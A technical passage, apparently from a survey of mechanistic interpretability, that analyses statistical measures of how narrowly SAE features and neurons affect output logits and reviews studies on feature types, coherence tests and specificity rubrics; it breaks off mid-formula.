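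The Gini coefficient, the coefficient of variation and the max/min ratio only make sense for positive entries. P's top four entries are 7, −1, −1 and −1, which give a Gini coefficient of 1.5, a coefficient of variation of 3.46 and a max/min ratio of −7. Q's top four are all equal, so its values are 0, 0 and 1. In a real vocabulary, the top 100 entries of a centred footprint are nearly always positive, so nonsensical results like P's are unlikely. However, the values still depend on where zero is. Adding 2 to all of P's entries changes its Gini coefficient to 0.5, its coefficient of variation to 1.15 and its max/min ratio to 9.

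### Zero point, scale and sign

A footprint's zero point is arbitrary and its scale is partly arbitrary, so a measure of concentration should ideally not depend on either. It should depend on the sign of the effects only if the purpose is to separate promotion from suppression.

| Measure | Same after adding a constant? | Same after rescaling? | Depends on sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | yes | no | no |
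| Skewness | yes | yes | yes |
| Excess kurtosis | yes | yes | no |
| Absolute-mass entropy, top-k share | no | yes | no |
| Participation ratio | no | yes | no |
| Length, largest absolute entry | no | no | no |
| Softmax entropy | yes | no | yes |
| Share of positive mass | no | yes | yes |
| Gini, coefficient of variation, max/min ratio | no | yes | yes |

Only skewness and excess kurtosis are unaffected by both arbitrary choices. For the other measures, centring the footprint first fixes the zero point, but the result can depend on how it is centred. P has a mean of 0 and a median of −1. Centring it on the median, as Bricken and colleagues do, turns it into one 8 and seven 0s. This lowers its absolute-mass entropy from 1.67 to 0 and its effective number of tokens from 5.3 to 1, although the probabilities don't change.

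Not centring can hide a footprint's shape. If a feature adds 5 to every logit, plus Gaussian variation with a standard deviation of 1, the effective number of tokens is about 98% of the vocabulary before centring and 75% after. Duan's formula has no centring step, so the entropy it gives depends on whether the model's loader has already centred W_U.

Rescaling does not change absolute-mass entropy, because the factor cancels from every share, but it does change softmax entropy. Doubling Q lowers its softmax entropy from 1.75 to 1.48. Multiplying Q by larger factors brings it closer to ln 4, or 1.39, as the four tokens with positive entries take nearly all the probability.

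Rescaling two footprints by the same factor can even reverse which one has the higher softmax entropy. A footprint of four 4s and four −4s has an entropy of 1.39, far above P's 0.02. Dividing both footprints by 10 puts its entropy just below P's, at 2.01 against 2.03. The order reverses because entropy depends mostly on the variance of the entries when the scale is small, but on how far the top entry is ahead of the next when the scale is large.

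This matters because Liu and Deng apply the final normalisation to a decoder direction by itself. For a direction of length 1 in Gemma-2-9B, whose residual stream has 3,584 entries, this step multiplies the footprint by about 60, ignoring the gains, which has the same effect on the softmax as lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/60. As the example above shows, even multiplying all the features' footprints by the same factor can change which features have the lowest entropy.

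One scale with a physical meaning is f/σ, the factor that turns a footprint into an attribution. In the earlier attribution example, this means multiplying the footprint by 4 before taking the softmax. But finding typical values of f and σ requires running the model.

Reversing the signs in P gives a feature that strongly suppresses one token and slightly raises the other seven. Its excess kurtosis, absolute-mass entropy and participation ratio are the same as P's, but its softmax entropy is 1.95, close to the maximum of 2.08. Softmax entropy alone therefore barely distinguishes a feature that suppresses a few tokens from one that affects all tokens equally.

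### What chance would produce

The entropy or kurtosis of a footprint is hard to interpret without the value expected for an arbitrary direction. Each entry of a footprint is a sum of several hundred products, one for each entry of the residual stream. If the direction is unrelated to the vocabulary and the unembedding vectors are random and equally long, these sums closely follow a Gaussian distribution. A Gaussian is a natural baseline, especially since Bloom and Lin found that most footprints in layer 8 of GPT-2 small are roughly Gaussian with some outliers.

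The chance level of the absolute-mass entropy follows from rewriting its formula:

H = ln( Σ_t |r_t| ) − Σ_t |r_t| ln|r_t| / Σ_t |r_t|

Rescaling doesn't matter, so let the standard deviation be 1. The average of |r_t| is then √(2/π), which makes the first term ln V + ½ ln(2/π). The second term is the average of ln|r_t| with each token weighted by |r_t|. For a Gaussian, this integral equals ½ (ln 2 − γ), where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Together they give:

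H ≈ ln V − ½ (ln π − γ) ≈ ln V − 0.284

Since exp(−0.284) is 0.753, the effective number of tokens in a Gaussian footprint is about 75% of the vocabulary, regardless of vocabulary size. For GPT-2, that is 37,800 tokens, which corresponds to an entropy of 10.54, compared with a maximum of 10.82.

An unstructured footprint is therefore within 3% of the maximum entropy. Real footprints tend to fall in the same narrow range, because a few outliers among 50,000 entries hold very little of the absolute mass. Entropy is often divided by ln V to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, but this makes the gap between a footprint's entropy and the maximum even harder to see. A Gaussian footprint scores 0.974 in GPT-2's vocabulary and 0.977 in Gemma 2's, which has 256,000 tokens. Dividing exp(H) by V is more useful, because a Gaussian footprint then scores 75% in both.

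The crowding that Liu and Deng saw without the normalisation probably has a different cause. They computed the entropy of a softmax over the top 100 tokens. When the scores differ by much less than 1, this softmax is almost uniform whatever the shape of the score distribution, and its entropy is about ln 100 minus half the variance of the 100 scores.

Their results for another kind of score show how strong this effect is. To find which input tokens switch a feature on, they multiply its encoder vector by the token embeddings, without normalisation. In the layers they used for calibration, the median top-100 entropies were 4.6048 for Gemma-2-2B, 4.6050 for Gemma-2-9B and 4.5976 for Llama-3.1-8B, against a maximum of 4.6052 (ln 100). By the variance formula, the Gemma-2-9B median corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.02 among the top 100 scores.

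For footprints with the normalisation, the corresponding medians were 0.61, 0.55 and 2.91, or about 1.8, 1.7 and 18 effective tokens out of 100. A difference in the overall scale of the unembedding matrices, including their gains, could produce the gap between Llama and Gemma even if their footprints had identical shapes, so these figures do not establish that Llama's features are ten times as broad as Gemma's.

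### Random directions as a baseline

The Gaussian calculation assumes that all unembedding vectors are equally long, which they are not in trained models. Since tokens with longer vectors get larger entries, a random direction's footprint is a mixture of Gaussians of different widths, and such a mixture has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. If the entries are otherwise independent, its excess kurtosis is:

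excess kurtosis of a random direction ≈ 3 · variance(|u_t|²) / (mean of |u_t|²)²

If 1% of tokens have vectors three times as long as the rest, the logit effects of a random direction have an excess kurtosis of about 1.6 instead of 0, even though the direction has no connection with any token. The effective number of tokens falls only from 75% of the vocabulary to 74%.

The effect is stronger in the eight-token example, where the first token's vector is five times as long as the others. Half of all directions in that example have an excess kurtosis above 2.0. P's value of 3.14 is still the highest possible, but it is much less remarkable compared with 2.0 than with 0.

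Avrahamy and colleagues ran into the same problem in practice. They rotated the weight vectors of neurons to maximize the kurtosis of the footprint, and the search often ended at "glitch tokens", which rarely appeared in the model's training data and have vectors of extreme length. They had to exclude known glitch tokens to get meaningful results.

A better baseline is to pass a thousand random directions through the model's real W_U, with the same gains and centring as for the features, and compute the same measure for each. One can then express a feature's value as a percentile of the random values. Long unembedding vectors raise the kurtosis of the baseline as well as that of the features, so they no longer make every feature look concentrated.

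The random directions also show how much a measure varies by chance. This variation is larger than it would be if the entries were independent, because they all derive from the same 768 numbers and tokens with similar vectors get similar entries. For 50,257 independent Gaussian entries, the excess kurtosis would have a standard deviation of only 0.02, so a value of 0.1 would look highly significant.

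Avrahamy and colleagues used published checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B to measure the median kurtosis of its neurons over 4 trillion tokens of training. It started near zero, as expected from the Gaussian calculation for random weights, then rose sharply early in training. It became highest around layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers. They conclude that the model learns this structure, which is plausible. However, training changes both the neurons and the unembedding matrix, and comparing the trained model with the untrained one does not separate their effects. Measuring the kurtosis of random directions projected through the trained matrix would show how much of the rise comes from the matrix alone.

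Random neurons or features from the same layer can also serve as a baseline, which Avrahamy and colleagues use elsewhere in their work. This comparison shows whether a direction is unusual among those the model has learned, but not whether it differs from chance, because the learned directions could all be far from chance.

### How far the measures agree

The next table gives five measures for four idealised footprints over GPT-2's vocabulary. The first is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 logit. In the second, one token has an entry of 28 and the rest are Gaussian. In the third, 100 tokens have entries of 5 and the rest are Gaussian. The fourth resembles Q, with half of the tokens at 1 and half at −1.

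| Measure | Gaussian | One token at 28 | 100 tokens at 5 | Half at 1, half at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 0 | 11.8 | 0.85 | −2 |
| Participation ratio | 16,800 | 3,400 | 13,000 | 50,257 |
| Effective number of tokens, exp(H) | 37,840 | 37,780 | 37,510 | 50,257 |
| Top-100 share of absolute mass | 0.84% | 0.90% | 1.23% | 0.20% |
| Softmax entropy, top 100 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

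The footprint with a single peak is by far the most concentrated by kurtosis and participation ratio, but the footprint with the group of 100 tokens is the most concentrated by absolute-mass entropy and top-100 share. Both rankings are correct. The first two measures use a fourth power, which gives more weight to one huge effect, while the other two use absolute mass, which gives more weight to the larger total effect of a group.

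A peak 28 times the typical size, which would be obvious on a plot, lowers the effective number of tokens by only 0.2%, and the group of 100 lowers it by only 0.9%. Finding narrow features with absolute-mass entropy therefore requires reading it to the third decimal place. The measure is more useful for finding footprints like the last one, whose effective number of tokens is well above the chance level.

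Top-100 softmax entropy can miss concentration on a group of tokens. It reaches its maximum for the footprint with 100 promoted tokens, because their effects are all equal and the calculation includes no other tokens. A feature that promotes a well-defined class of 100 tokens therefore looks even less concentrated than a Gaussian. Computing the entropy over the whole vocabulary would solve this problem, but the measure would still depend on scale.

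The choice of k matters for top-k shares too. For the footprint with 100 tokens at 5, the top-10 share is 0.12% against 0.10% for a Gaussian, and the top-1,000 share is 7.2% against 6.7%. The contrast is greatest at k = 100, the size of the group. Since this size is not usually known in advance, it helps to compute the share for several values of k and compare each with its own baseline, which takes little extra computation.

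Liu and Deng made the broadest comparison of measures on real features. They computed 23 measures for every feature of one SAE at layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, then correlated the feature rankings from each pair of measures. The 23 include the concentration measures above, at several values of k, and properties of the top tokens themselves, such as shared prefixes, capitalisation and leading spaces. The measures fell into distinct clusters and were highly correlated within each one, so many of the 23 are redundant.

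Liu and Deng kept three measures that overlap less: top-100 softmax entropy, the similarity in spelling among the ten most promoted tokens, and the average cosine similarity between those tokens' embeddings. They calculate spelling similarity from the number of single-character edits that turn one token into another. Across the layers of Gemma-2-9B, the average rank correlations between the three measures, ignoring sign, were between 0.53 and 0.69. When squared, these correlations imply that a feature's rank on one measure accounts for roughly 28% to 48% of the variation in its rank on another.

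That agreement is moderate, and it suggests that features with a sharp peak also tend to have related tokens at the top. It doesn't show how well different measures of concentration agree, since only one of the three measures concentration. Their measures don't include kurtosis or absolute-mass entropy.

It is also somewhat unclear which entropy the correlations describe. Liu and Deng's scatter plots for layer 27 are labelled "No Layernorm", but their plot of the entropy's distribution applies the normalisation. Without normalisation, softmax entropy measures nearly the same thing as the variance of the top 100 scores. The correlations could differ for the normalised version, which ranks features partly by the gap between the highest entries.

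### Variation between features

In all of these measures, dispersion means the spread of one feature's effects over the tokens. Duan also uses the word for how much the size of the footprint varies from one feature to another, measured as the standard deviation of the footprints' lengths divided by their mean.

The results are 0.192 for GPT-2 small, 0.193 for Pythia-70M, 0.193 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.268 for Llama-3.1-8B. They do not show whether any footprint is narrow or broad. If every feature in a dictionary had P's footprint, the dispersion in this sense would be zero, although each feature acts mainly on one token. A dictionary made up only of multiples of Q's footprint, which are all as broad as possible, could have any dispersion.

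Llama's figure, 0.268, is the highest of the four, and Duan links it to the strong predictive signal he found in the direct-logit measures for that model. But most of it may reflect the varying decoder lengths in Llama's dictionary, whose standard deviation is 0.261 times their mean.

One can estimate how much is left over. If a footprint's length is the product of two independent quantities, the decoder's length and the footprint's length per unit of decoder length, their relative variations c_1 and c_2 combine as follows:

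1 + c² = (1 + c_1²)(1 + c_2²)

With c at 0.268 and c_1 at 0.261, c_2 is about 0.06, compared with 0.19 in the other three dictionaries. On this estimate, the features in Llama's dictionary would vary less than those in the other three if their decoder directions had equal lengths. The independence assumption may be wrong, because longer decoder directions could tend to align less well with the unembedding vectors. Rescaling every direction to length 1 and measuring the footprints again would settle the question.

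## The shapes of footprint found in trained models

Researchers first sorted individual neurons into types by the shape of their direct effects on the logits, and these types were later adapted for SAE features. The neuron work is more systematic because it covers every layer of several models.

### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models that start from different random weights learn the same neurons. The paper compares five such models, all GPT-2 medium, by correlating the activations of every pair of neurons across models over 100 million tokens. It counts a neuron as universal if its average correlation with its best matches in the other models exceeds a random baseline by more than 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the first model qualified.

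To find out what the universal neurons do, they multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding, which gives the neuron's direct effect on every token. Three patterns were common:

- **Prediction neurons** raise the logits of a related set of tokens and leave most others nearly unchanged. One raises whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.
- **Suppression neurons** lower the logits of a related set. One lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
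- **Partition neurons** split the vocabulary in two. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis, but skewness is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons. Partition neurons have high variance because they shift the logits of most tokens in the vocabulary. To compare layers, Gurnee and colleagues computed kurtosis and skewness from the cosines between each neuron's output weights and the unembedding vectors, so that tokens with long unembedding vectors would not distort the results.

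Almost all the universal neurons in later layers belong to one of these types. Among all neurons, universal or not, Gurnee and colleagues found that prediction neurons become steadily more common from about the middle of the model until the very end, where suppression neurons suddenly become much more numerous. All five copies of GPT-2 medium show this pattern. GPT-2 ties its embeddings, which might have caused this pattern, so they repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and got largely the same results.

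A suppression neuron that lowers the logits of years fires far more often when the next token is a year than when it isn't. Gurnee and colleagues conjecture that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many prediction and suppression neurons for the same class together produce a well-calibrated estimate. Someone who looked only at this neuron's activations would probably guess, wrongly, that it promotes years.

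Entropy neurons, which act by changing σ, have almost no direct effect on any token. Neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has the 15th-largest weights in the model, but its logit effects have the lowest variance. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at higher values, σ rose steeply. This shrank all the logits and made the model less certain, but barely changed the ranking of the tokens. A neuron one layer earlier writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.886) and makes the model more certain. A component with a nearly flat footprint can therefore have a large effect on the output, even in the last layer, where no later layer can respond to it.

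None of this gives exact boundaries between the types, so *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) had to choose cutoffs. It classed the 1,000 neurons with the highest variance as partition neurons, which put the variance cutoff at 0.0007. It then set the kurtosis cutoff for prediction and suppression neurons high enough that no neuron belonged to both groups, which required an excess kurtosis of 231. This suggests that at least one of the 1,000 highest-variance neurons also had extremely heavy tails, so the two properties can occur together.

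The variance cutoff can't be reused in other models either. If it applies to cosines, as the skewness in the same analysis does, the cosines for a random direction in a residual stream with n entries have a variance of about 1/n. In GPT-2 medium, n is 1,024, so the variance is about 0.001 and the average random direction would count as a partition neuron.

Gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the residual stream, can have negative activations. A negative activation turns promotion into suppression, so the sign of the skewness alone no longer separates the two types of neuron. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* combines that sign with the sign of the cosine between the neuron's two input vectors. SAE features with a ReLU don't have this problem because their activations are never negative.

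### Feature types in GPT-2 small

*Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* looks for the same patterns in SAE features at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Bloom and Lin plotted the skewness of each footprint against the logarithm of its kurtosis, coloured the points by standard deviation, and inspected features from different regions of the plot.

Feature 6649 is typical of the roughly Gaussian majority. Its highest outliers are words to do with statistics, while its lowest have no evident theme. Bloom and Lin describe four types that depart from this:

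| Type | Statistics | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | High kurtosis, low standard deviation | One token or a small set, most noticeably closing brackets and closing quotation marks |
| Partition | High standard deviation, positive skewness, low kurtosis | About half the vocabulary, divided by leading spaces and capital letters; feature 4467 raises tokens without a leading space |
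| Prediction | High skewness, standard deviation between 0.03 and 0.07 | Classes such as digits, all-capital tokens or one verb form; feature 5382 raises verbs ending in "-ing" |
| Suppression | Negative skewness, low kurtosis | Possibly a more specific set than for partition features, again involving spaces and capitals |

The partition features often have two clear peaks, one for each half of the vocabulary. Plotting tokens with and without a leading space in different colours makes the function of feature 4467 clear, though it is not obvious from the feature's Neuronpedia page.

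Feature 5382 was, if anything, more consistent than the word list Bloom and Lin checked it against. The listed tokens it did not promote included "Viking", "Ring" and "String", which their automatic tagger had labelled as verbs. Another prediction feature, 18006, promotes past-tense verbs and past participles.

The names used for neurons don't correspond exactly to those used for features. Local context features are statistically closest to prediction neurons, since both have high kurtosis and affect few tokens. Suppression neurons and suppression features both have negative skewness but little else in common, since the neurons have high kurtosis and the features have low kurtosis. Bloom and Lin were unsure whether there is a clear boundary between suppression and partition features.

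A simple calculation shows why that boundary is blurred. GPT-2's vocabulary has 33,135 tokens that begin with a space and 17,122 that don't. Suppose that a footprint is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, except that the feature raises every token in one group by a fixed amount. The number of tokens in the group and the size of the increase then determine the statistics:

| Group raised | Tokens in group | Increase | Standard deviation | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
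|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets (assumed number) | 20 | 15 | 1.04 | 1.2 | 17 |
| Tokens tagged as "-ing" verbs | 1,873 | 3 | 1.15 | 0.59 | 1.3 |
| No leading space | 17,122 | 3 | 1.74 | 0.37 | −0.69 |
| Leading space | 33,135 | 3 | 1.74 | −0.37 | −0.69 |

These four footprints roughly match the local context, prediction, partition and suppression types. But the last two divide the vocabulary in the same way, with opposite signs. The skewness is negative in the last row only because most tokens have a leading space. Some suppression features may therefore be ordinary partition features that favour a leading space, like Gurnee and colleagues' example of a partition neuron.

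The calculation also suggests that the types lie on a continuum. The formula has no cutoff between a feature that raises the logits of 200 tokens and one that raises 2,000, and these statistics may not distinguish a weak effect on a small group of tokens from a Gaussian distribution.

Bloom and Lin's examples show that all these shapes exist in one layer of one small model, but we don't know how common each type is. They set no exact thresholds, did not count the features of each type, and did not examine other layers or models in detail.

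### A test for coherent tokens

Liu and Deng give proportions, but for a narrower property. They call a feature "semantic" if its footprint picks out a coherent group of tokens. To qualify, the footprint must score high on spelling similarity, high on embedding similarity and low on top-100 entropy, the three measures they kept. "Token-coherent" would be more precise, since the tests do not involve the texts on which the feature fires.

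The three measures vary smoothly between features, with no natural gap for a cutoff. Liu and Deng therefore inspected features by hand at several settings, then set each cutoff at the median for a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They chose this depth because features there already make clear predictions, without the extreme specialisation of the last layers. They used the same cutoffs in every other layer.

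| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer used to set the cutoffs | 16 | 27 | 20 |
| Minimum spelling similarity | 0.157 | 0.195 | 0.154 |
| Minimum embedding similarity | 0.292 | 0.332 | 0.092 |
| Maximum top-100 entropy | 0.61 | 0.55 | 2.91 |
| Average share of features that pass all three | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |

In layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, one of the features that pass promotes "your" and its equivalents in Thai, Korean and Lithuanian. Another promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "chilled" and related words. A third promotes "Ex", "ex" and "EX" along with fragments such as "exh", so a feature can also pass because its tokens share letters, if the other two measures are favourable.

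The pass rates depend partly on how the cutoffs were set. Each cutoff is the median in the calibration layer, so half of that layer's features pass each test by definition. If the tests were independent, 12.5% of features would pass all three, and if they always agreed, 50% would. A rate of about a quarter is therefore expected if the measures are moderately correlated, and it would be much the same in a model whose features were all twice as coherent.

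The models also have different cutoffs. A Llama feature can pass with much higher entropy and much lower embedding similarity than a Gemma feature can, so the pass rates of 20.8% in Llama and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B do not show that Llama has fewer coherent features by a common standard.

Liu and Deng also left out one test at a time, and the pass rate rose each time. This shows that no test is redundant. They take it as confirmation that the tests complement each other, but that is a stronger conclusion than the result supports, since dropping a requirement can never lower a pass rate.

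The three-quarters of features that fail may still have a clear function. A feature that raises nearly 1,900 "-ing" verbs by similar amounts could fail because its top 100 tokens have nearly equal effects and the verbs' stems differ in spelling and meaning. A partition feature could fail for the same reasons. The tests also cover only promoted tokens, so if a feature strongly suppresses a group of related words, its result still depends on the unrelated tokens at the top of its list.

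### Changes with depth

In both Gemma models, the share of token-coherent features is high in the first layers, falls towards the middle and rises again at the end. In Llama, it starts near zero and rises to more than 50% in the last layer.

Liu and Deng repeated the tests on the reading side, using each feature's encoder vector and the token embeddings. For Llama, the result is the reverse of the first one. The pass rate is very high in the first layers, falls quickly and is negligible after about a third of the model. The curves for the two sides cross at layer 11, where both are below 1%. For Gemma, the reading-side curve is also U-shaped, with average rates of 24.7% and 25.2%.

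They interpret early-layer features as specialising in recognising the input token, and late-layer features as specialising in predicting the output token. Llama has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and each kind of feature is visible in only one of the two.

Gemma looks different because its embeddings are tied. In an early layer, the residual stream still consists largely of the current token's embedding, so an SAE needs features that represent that token. In a tied model, such a feature also appears to promote the token it represents, so it passes the tests for output tokens. It fails them in an untied model, where a token's embedding has no special relation to its unembedding vector.

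If this explanation is right, the high pass rate in Gemma's early layers mostly reflects input tokens. GPT-2 small also ties its input and output embeddings, and the same puzzle arises there for a single feature, the one for women's names.

Gemma's two curves are not independent evidence for the U, because they come from similar calculations. Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and each feature's encoder and decoder vectors point in similar directions. Liu and Deng measured an average cosine of about 0.8 between the two vectors in Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in the early layers. The average was much lower throughout Llama.

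The evidence that tying causes the difference comes from comparing two model families that also differ in other ways. Their SAEs come from separate projects, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and have 16,384 features per layer for Gemma-2-9B and 32,768 for Llama. A cleaner test would be to train the same model with and without tied embeddings, then train SAEs on both using the same setup. Still, tying is the most likely explanation for the early layers, because the mechanism is simple and follows from the algebra.

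The rise in the late layers needs a different explanation, since it occurs in both families. It is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that prediction neurons become more numerous in the second half of GPT-2 and Pythia. The neuron results also raise the question of whether suppression features become common at the very end, which can't be determined from the feature results because Liu and Deng's tests would not detect such features.

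### How far the pass rates depend on the cutoffs

Liu and Deng tested how much the choice of the median mattered by moving all three cutoffs together from the 25th to the 75th percentile of strictness, using the same calibration layer throughout. The table gives the average share of features that pass on the output side.

| Model | 25th percentile | 40th | 50th | 60th | 75th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
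| Gemma-2-2B | 50.4% | 32.3% | 24.0% | 17.9% | 9.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.5% | 33.7% | 25.6% | 18.9% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.4% | 25.8% | 20.8% | 15.4% | 6.9% |

The share of Gemma's features that count as token-coherent ranges from a tenth to half, depending on the cutoffs. No percentile is better justified than the others, so the figure of about a quarter should not be quoted without the rule that produced it.

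The pattern across layers is much more stable. For each setting, Liu and Deng ranked the layers by pass rate and compared the ranking with the one from the median cutoffs. The rank correlation was at least 0.95 for all three models over the whole range. The correlation was lower on the reading side, with a minimum of 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B, but it stayed above about 0.87 for percentiles between 40 and 60.

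A high rank correlation means that the same layers stay near the top and the bottom, but the U could still become shallower or deeper as the cutoffs change. The test also leaves out combinations such as a strict entropy cutoff with a loose spelling cutoff, which would favour features with one dominant token over features with several related ones.

### The language-model judge

Liu and Deng checked their classification against the output of a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. From each of eight layers per model, they drew 1,000 features that passed all three tests and 1,000 that failed all three. They prompted Llama with the five tokens each feature promoted most, without the feature's classification, and asked for a yes or no on whether the tokens express one coherent meaning. They ran the same check on the reading side, for a total of six combinations of model and side.

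They report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On the output side of Gemma-2-9B, the judge and the tests agreed on 90.8% of features. With equal numbers of passing and failing features, chance agreement is about 50%, which gives a kappa of about 0.82. Across the six combinations, kappa averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.80 to 0.87.

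These values are high, but they come from the easiest cases. The features whose classification is most uncertain, those that pass one or two of the tests, never went to the judge. A random sample of all features would probably give a lower kappa.

The judge also had no independent evidence about the features, because its five tokens were the first five of the ten that the spelling and embedding tests use. Agreement between the judge and the tests shows that the tests are a quick substitute for reading a list of top tokens, which is useful when there are hundreds of thousands of lists. It does not show that the feature fires on related texts or that the rest of its footprint fits the same description.

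The tests and the judge also disagree on the output side. In Gemma-2-9B, the judge found a coherent meaning in about 14% of the features that had failed all three tests, compared with about 9% in Gemma-2-2B. These results depend partly on the judge's instructions, which define coherence by meaning and require it to answer no when a list is mainly punctuation or code symbols. A feature that promotes closing brackets would therefore count as incoherent, although it is one of the clearest narrow features in GPT-2 small.

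The judge assesses only the tokens. In a separate test, Liu and Deng removed features during a forward pass to see whether token-coherent features change the logits of their top tokens.

### Narrow directions inside broad ones

A footprint that looks Gaussian may be a sum of several narrow ones. If m independent footprints of equal size each have an excess kurtosis of K, their sum has an excess kurtosis of K / m. For example, the sum of fifty such footprints, each with an excess kurtosis of 50, would have an excess kurtosis of 1, which is not far from the Gaussian value of 0.

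Avrahamy and colleagues use this idea to decompose neurons. They first compare random neurons with "concept vectors", neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that earlier research had linked to single concepts. The median concept vector has a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. This supports a link between high kurtosis and a single concept, but concept vectors are also known for clear themes among their top tokens, so their high kurtosis is not very surprising.

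Their method, called ROTATE, takes a neuron's weight vector w and looks for a nearby vector v with a more concentrated footprint. It minimises the following loss, where K(v) is the excess kurtosis of v's footprint and λ sets the balance between the two aims:

loss = 1 − cos(w, v) − λ log(1 + K(v))

The first part of the loss keeps v close to the neuron's original weight vector w, and the last part rewards high kurtosis. The search only considers mirror images of w, so v always has the same length as w. Once it has found a direction, ROTATE masks the tokens with the most extreme logits and starts again, because repeated searches would otherwise end at the same direction. Fifty rounds give up to fifty directions per weight vector, which Avrahamy and colleagues call "vocabulary channels". Together, these channels reconstruct w with a cosine above 0.95, though this is partly expected because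 the loss favours directions close to w.

ROTATE was applied to 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the channels were evaluated in two ways. For the faithfulness score, a language model wrote texts that matched a channel's description and texts that did not, and the channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. For the completeness score, a language model had to pick the right channel description out of five for texts that strongly activate the neuron, so guessing would score 20%.

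For comparison, they ran the same test on the SAE features that best matched each neuron's weights, using two kinds of description. The table gives the better of the two results.

| Model and layer | Faithfulness, ROTATE | Faithfulness, SAE | Completeness, ROTATE | Completeness, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
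| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

ROTATE does better in every comparison, and random channels reach a faithfulness of only 0.17 to 0.25. But the SAEs were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose single neurons, so this is not a fair test of SAE features in general. Two simpler weight-based methods did no better than chance on Gemma, even though one of them also looks for non-Gaussian components. Maximising kurtosis is therefore not enough by itself, and the details of the search matter.

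Avrahamy and colleagues also combined the channel descriptions into descriptions of whole neurons in Llama. In 63% to 69% of comparisons on texts that activate a neuron moderately (ranks 100 to 500), a language-model judge chose the combined descriptions over descriptions based on the texts that activate the neuron most.

All these results concern the weights that determine when a neuron fires. Only one experiment tests the output weights, which produce the footprint. The researchers removed one channel from a neuron's output vector, inserted the vector into a prompt that makes the model put its content into words, and counted how often the channel's top 50 tokens appeared. Their frequency fell by 87% to 90%. A large drop is expected, since the removed channel is the direction that favours those tokens. The more informative result is that removing a different channel made them 14% to 24%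 more frequent on average, though with wide variation. At least for these neurons, a single output vector can combine several narrow effects that are largely separable.

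## What a narrow or broad footprint says about specificity

Measures of dispersion test only whether a feature raises the logits of few tokens. Suppose a feature raises the logits of three tokens and leaves the other 50,000 nearly unchanged. To conclude that it is specific to one thing, we would also have to assume that the three tokens have something in common, that the feature represents it, and that the feature fires only where it is present.

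Three properties therefore need separate tests:

| Property | Question | Evidence | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Do a few tokens carry most of the effect? | Decoder direction and W_U | Excess kurtosis |
| Coherence | Are the affected tokens related? | The tokens themselves | Similarity in spelling or embedding |
| Input specificity | When the feature fires, is one concept present? | Texts on which it fires | Anthropic's rubric, scored from 0 to 3 |

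A footprint's concentration and coherence depend on the feature's decoder direction, while the feature's input specificity depends on its encoder vector. The more alike these two vectors are, the more one can infer about the input from the footprint. They are much less alike in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-2-9B, so that inference is less reliable in Llama.

### Anthropic's specificity rubric

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet. They counted a feature as specific if the relevant concept was reliably present whenever the feature was active. For the Arabic feature in the earlier one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues could check this by estimating how likely Arabic tokens were when the feature fired. This check works only for concepts that correspond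 to a fixed set of tokens.

For more abstract features, Templeton and colleagues gave a second model, Claude 3 Opus, a description of the feature and a text with the activating words highlighted. The model then chose a score:

- **0:** the feature has nothing to do with the text
- **1:** it is related to the text, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted words
- **2:** it is loosely related to the highlighted words, or related to the words around them
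- **3:** it cleanly identifies the highlighted words

Templeton and colleagues scored about 1,000 activations for each of four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for transit infrastructure. Strong activations all matched the feature descriptions well, but weak ones matched less well. For example, the bridge feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They suggest several explanations, including that activation strength represents the model's confidence and that the SAE separates features imperfectly.

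The four features were picked for their simple interpretations, so their scores are not typical of the dictionary. In a random sample, features still scored significantly higher than neurons from the previous layer.

A feature can score high on specificity without firing on every instance of its concept. A feature that fires 1,000 times, 950 of them on mentions of the bridge, is highly specific even if it doesn't fire on another 9,000 mentions in the corpus. Templeton and colleagues call how reliably a feature fires on its concept "sensitivity", and found it harder to measure than specificity.

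### Token entropy on the input side

A cheaper measure of the input needs no language-model judge. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, count how often a feature fires on each token. If c_t is the number of times it fires on token t:

π_t = c_t / Σ_j c_j

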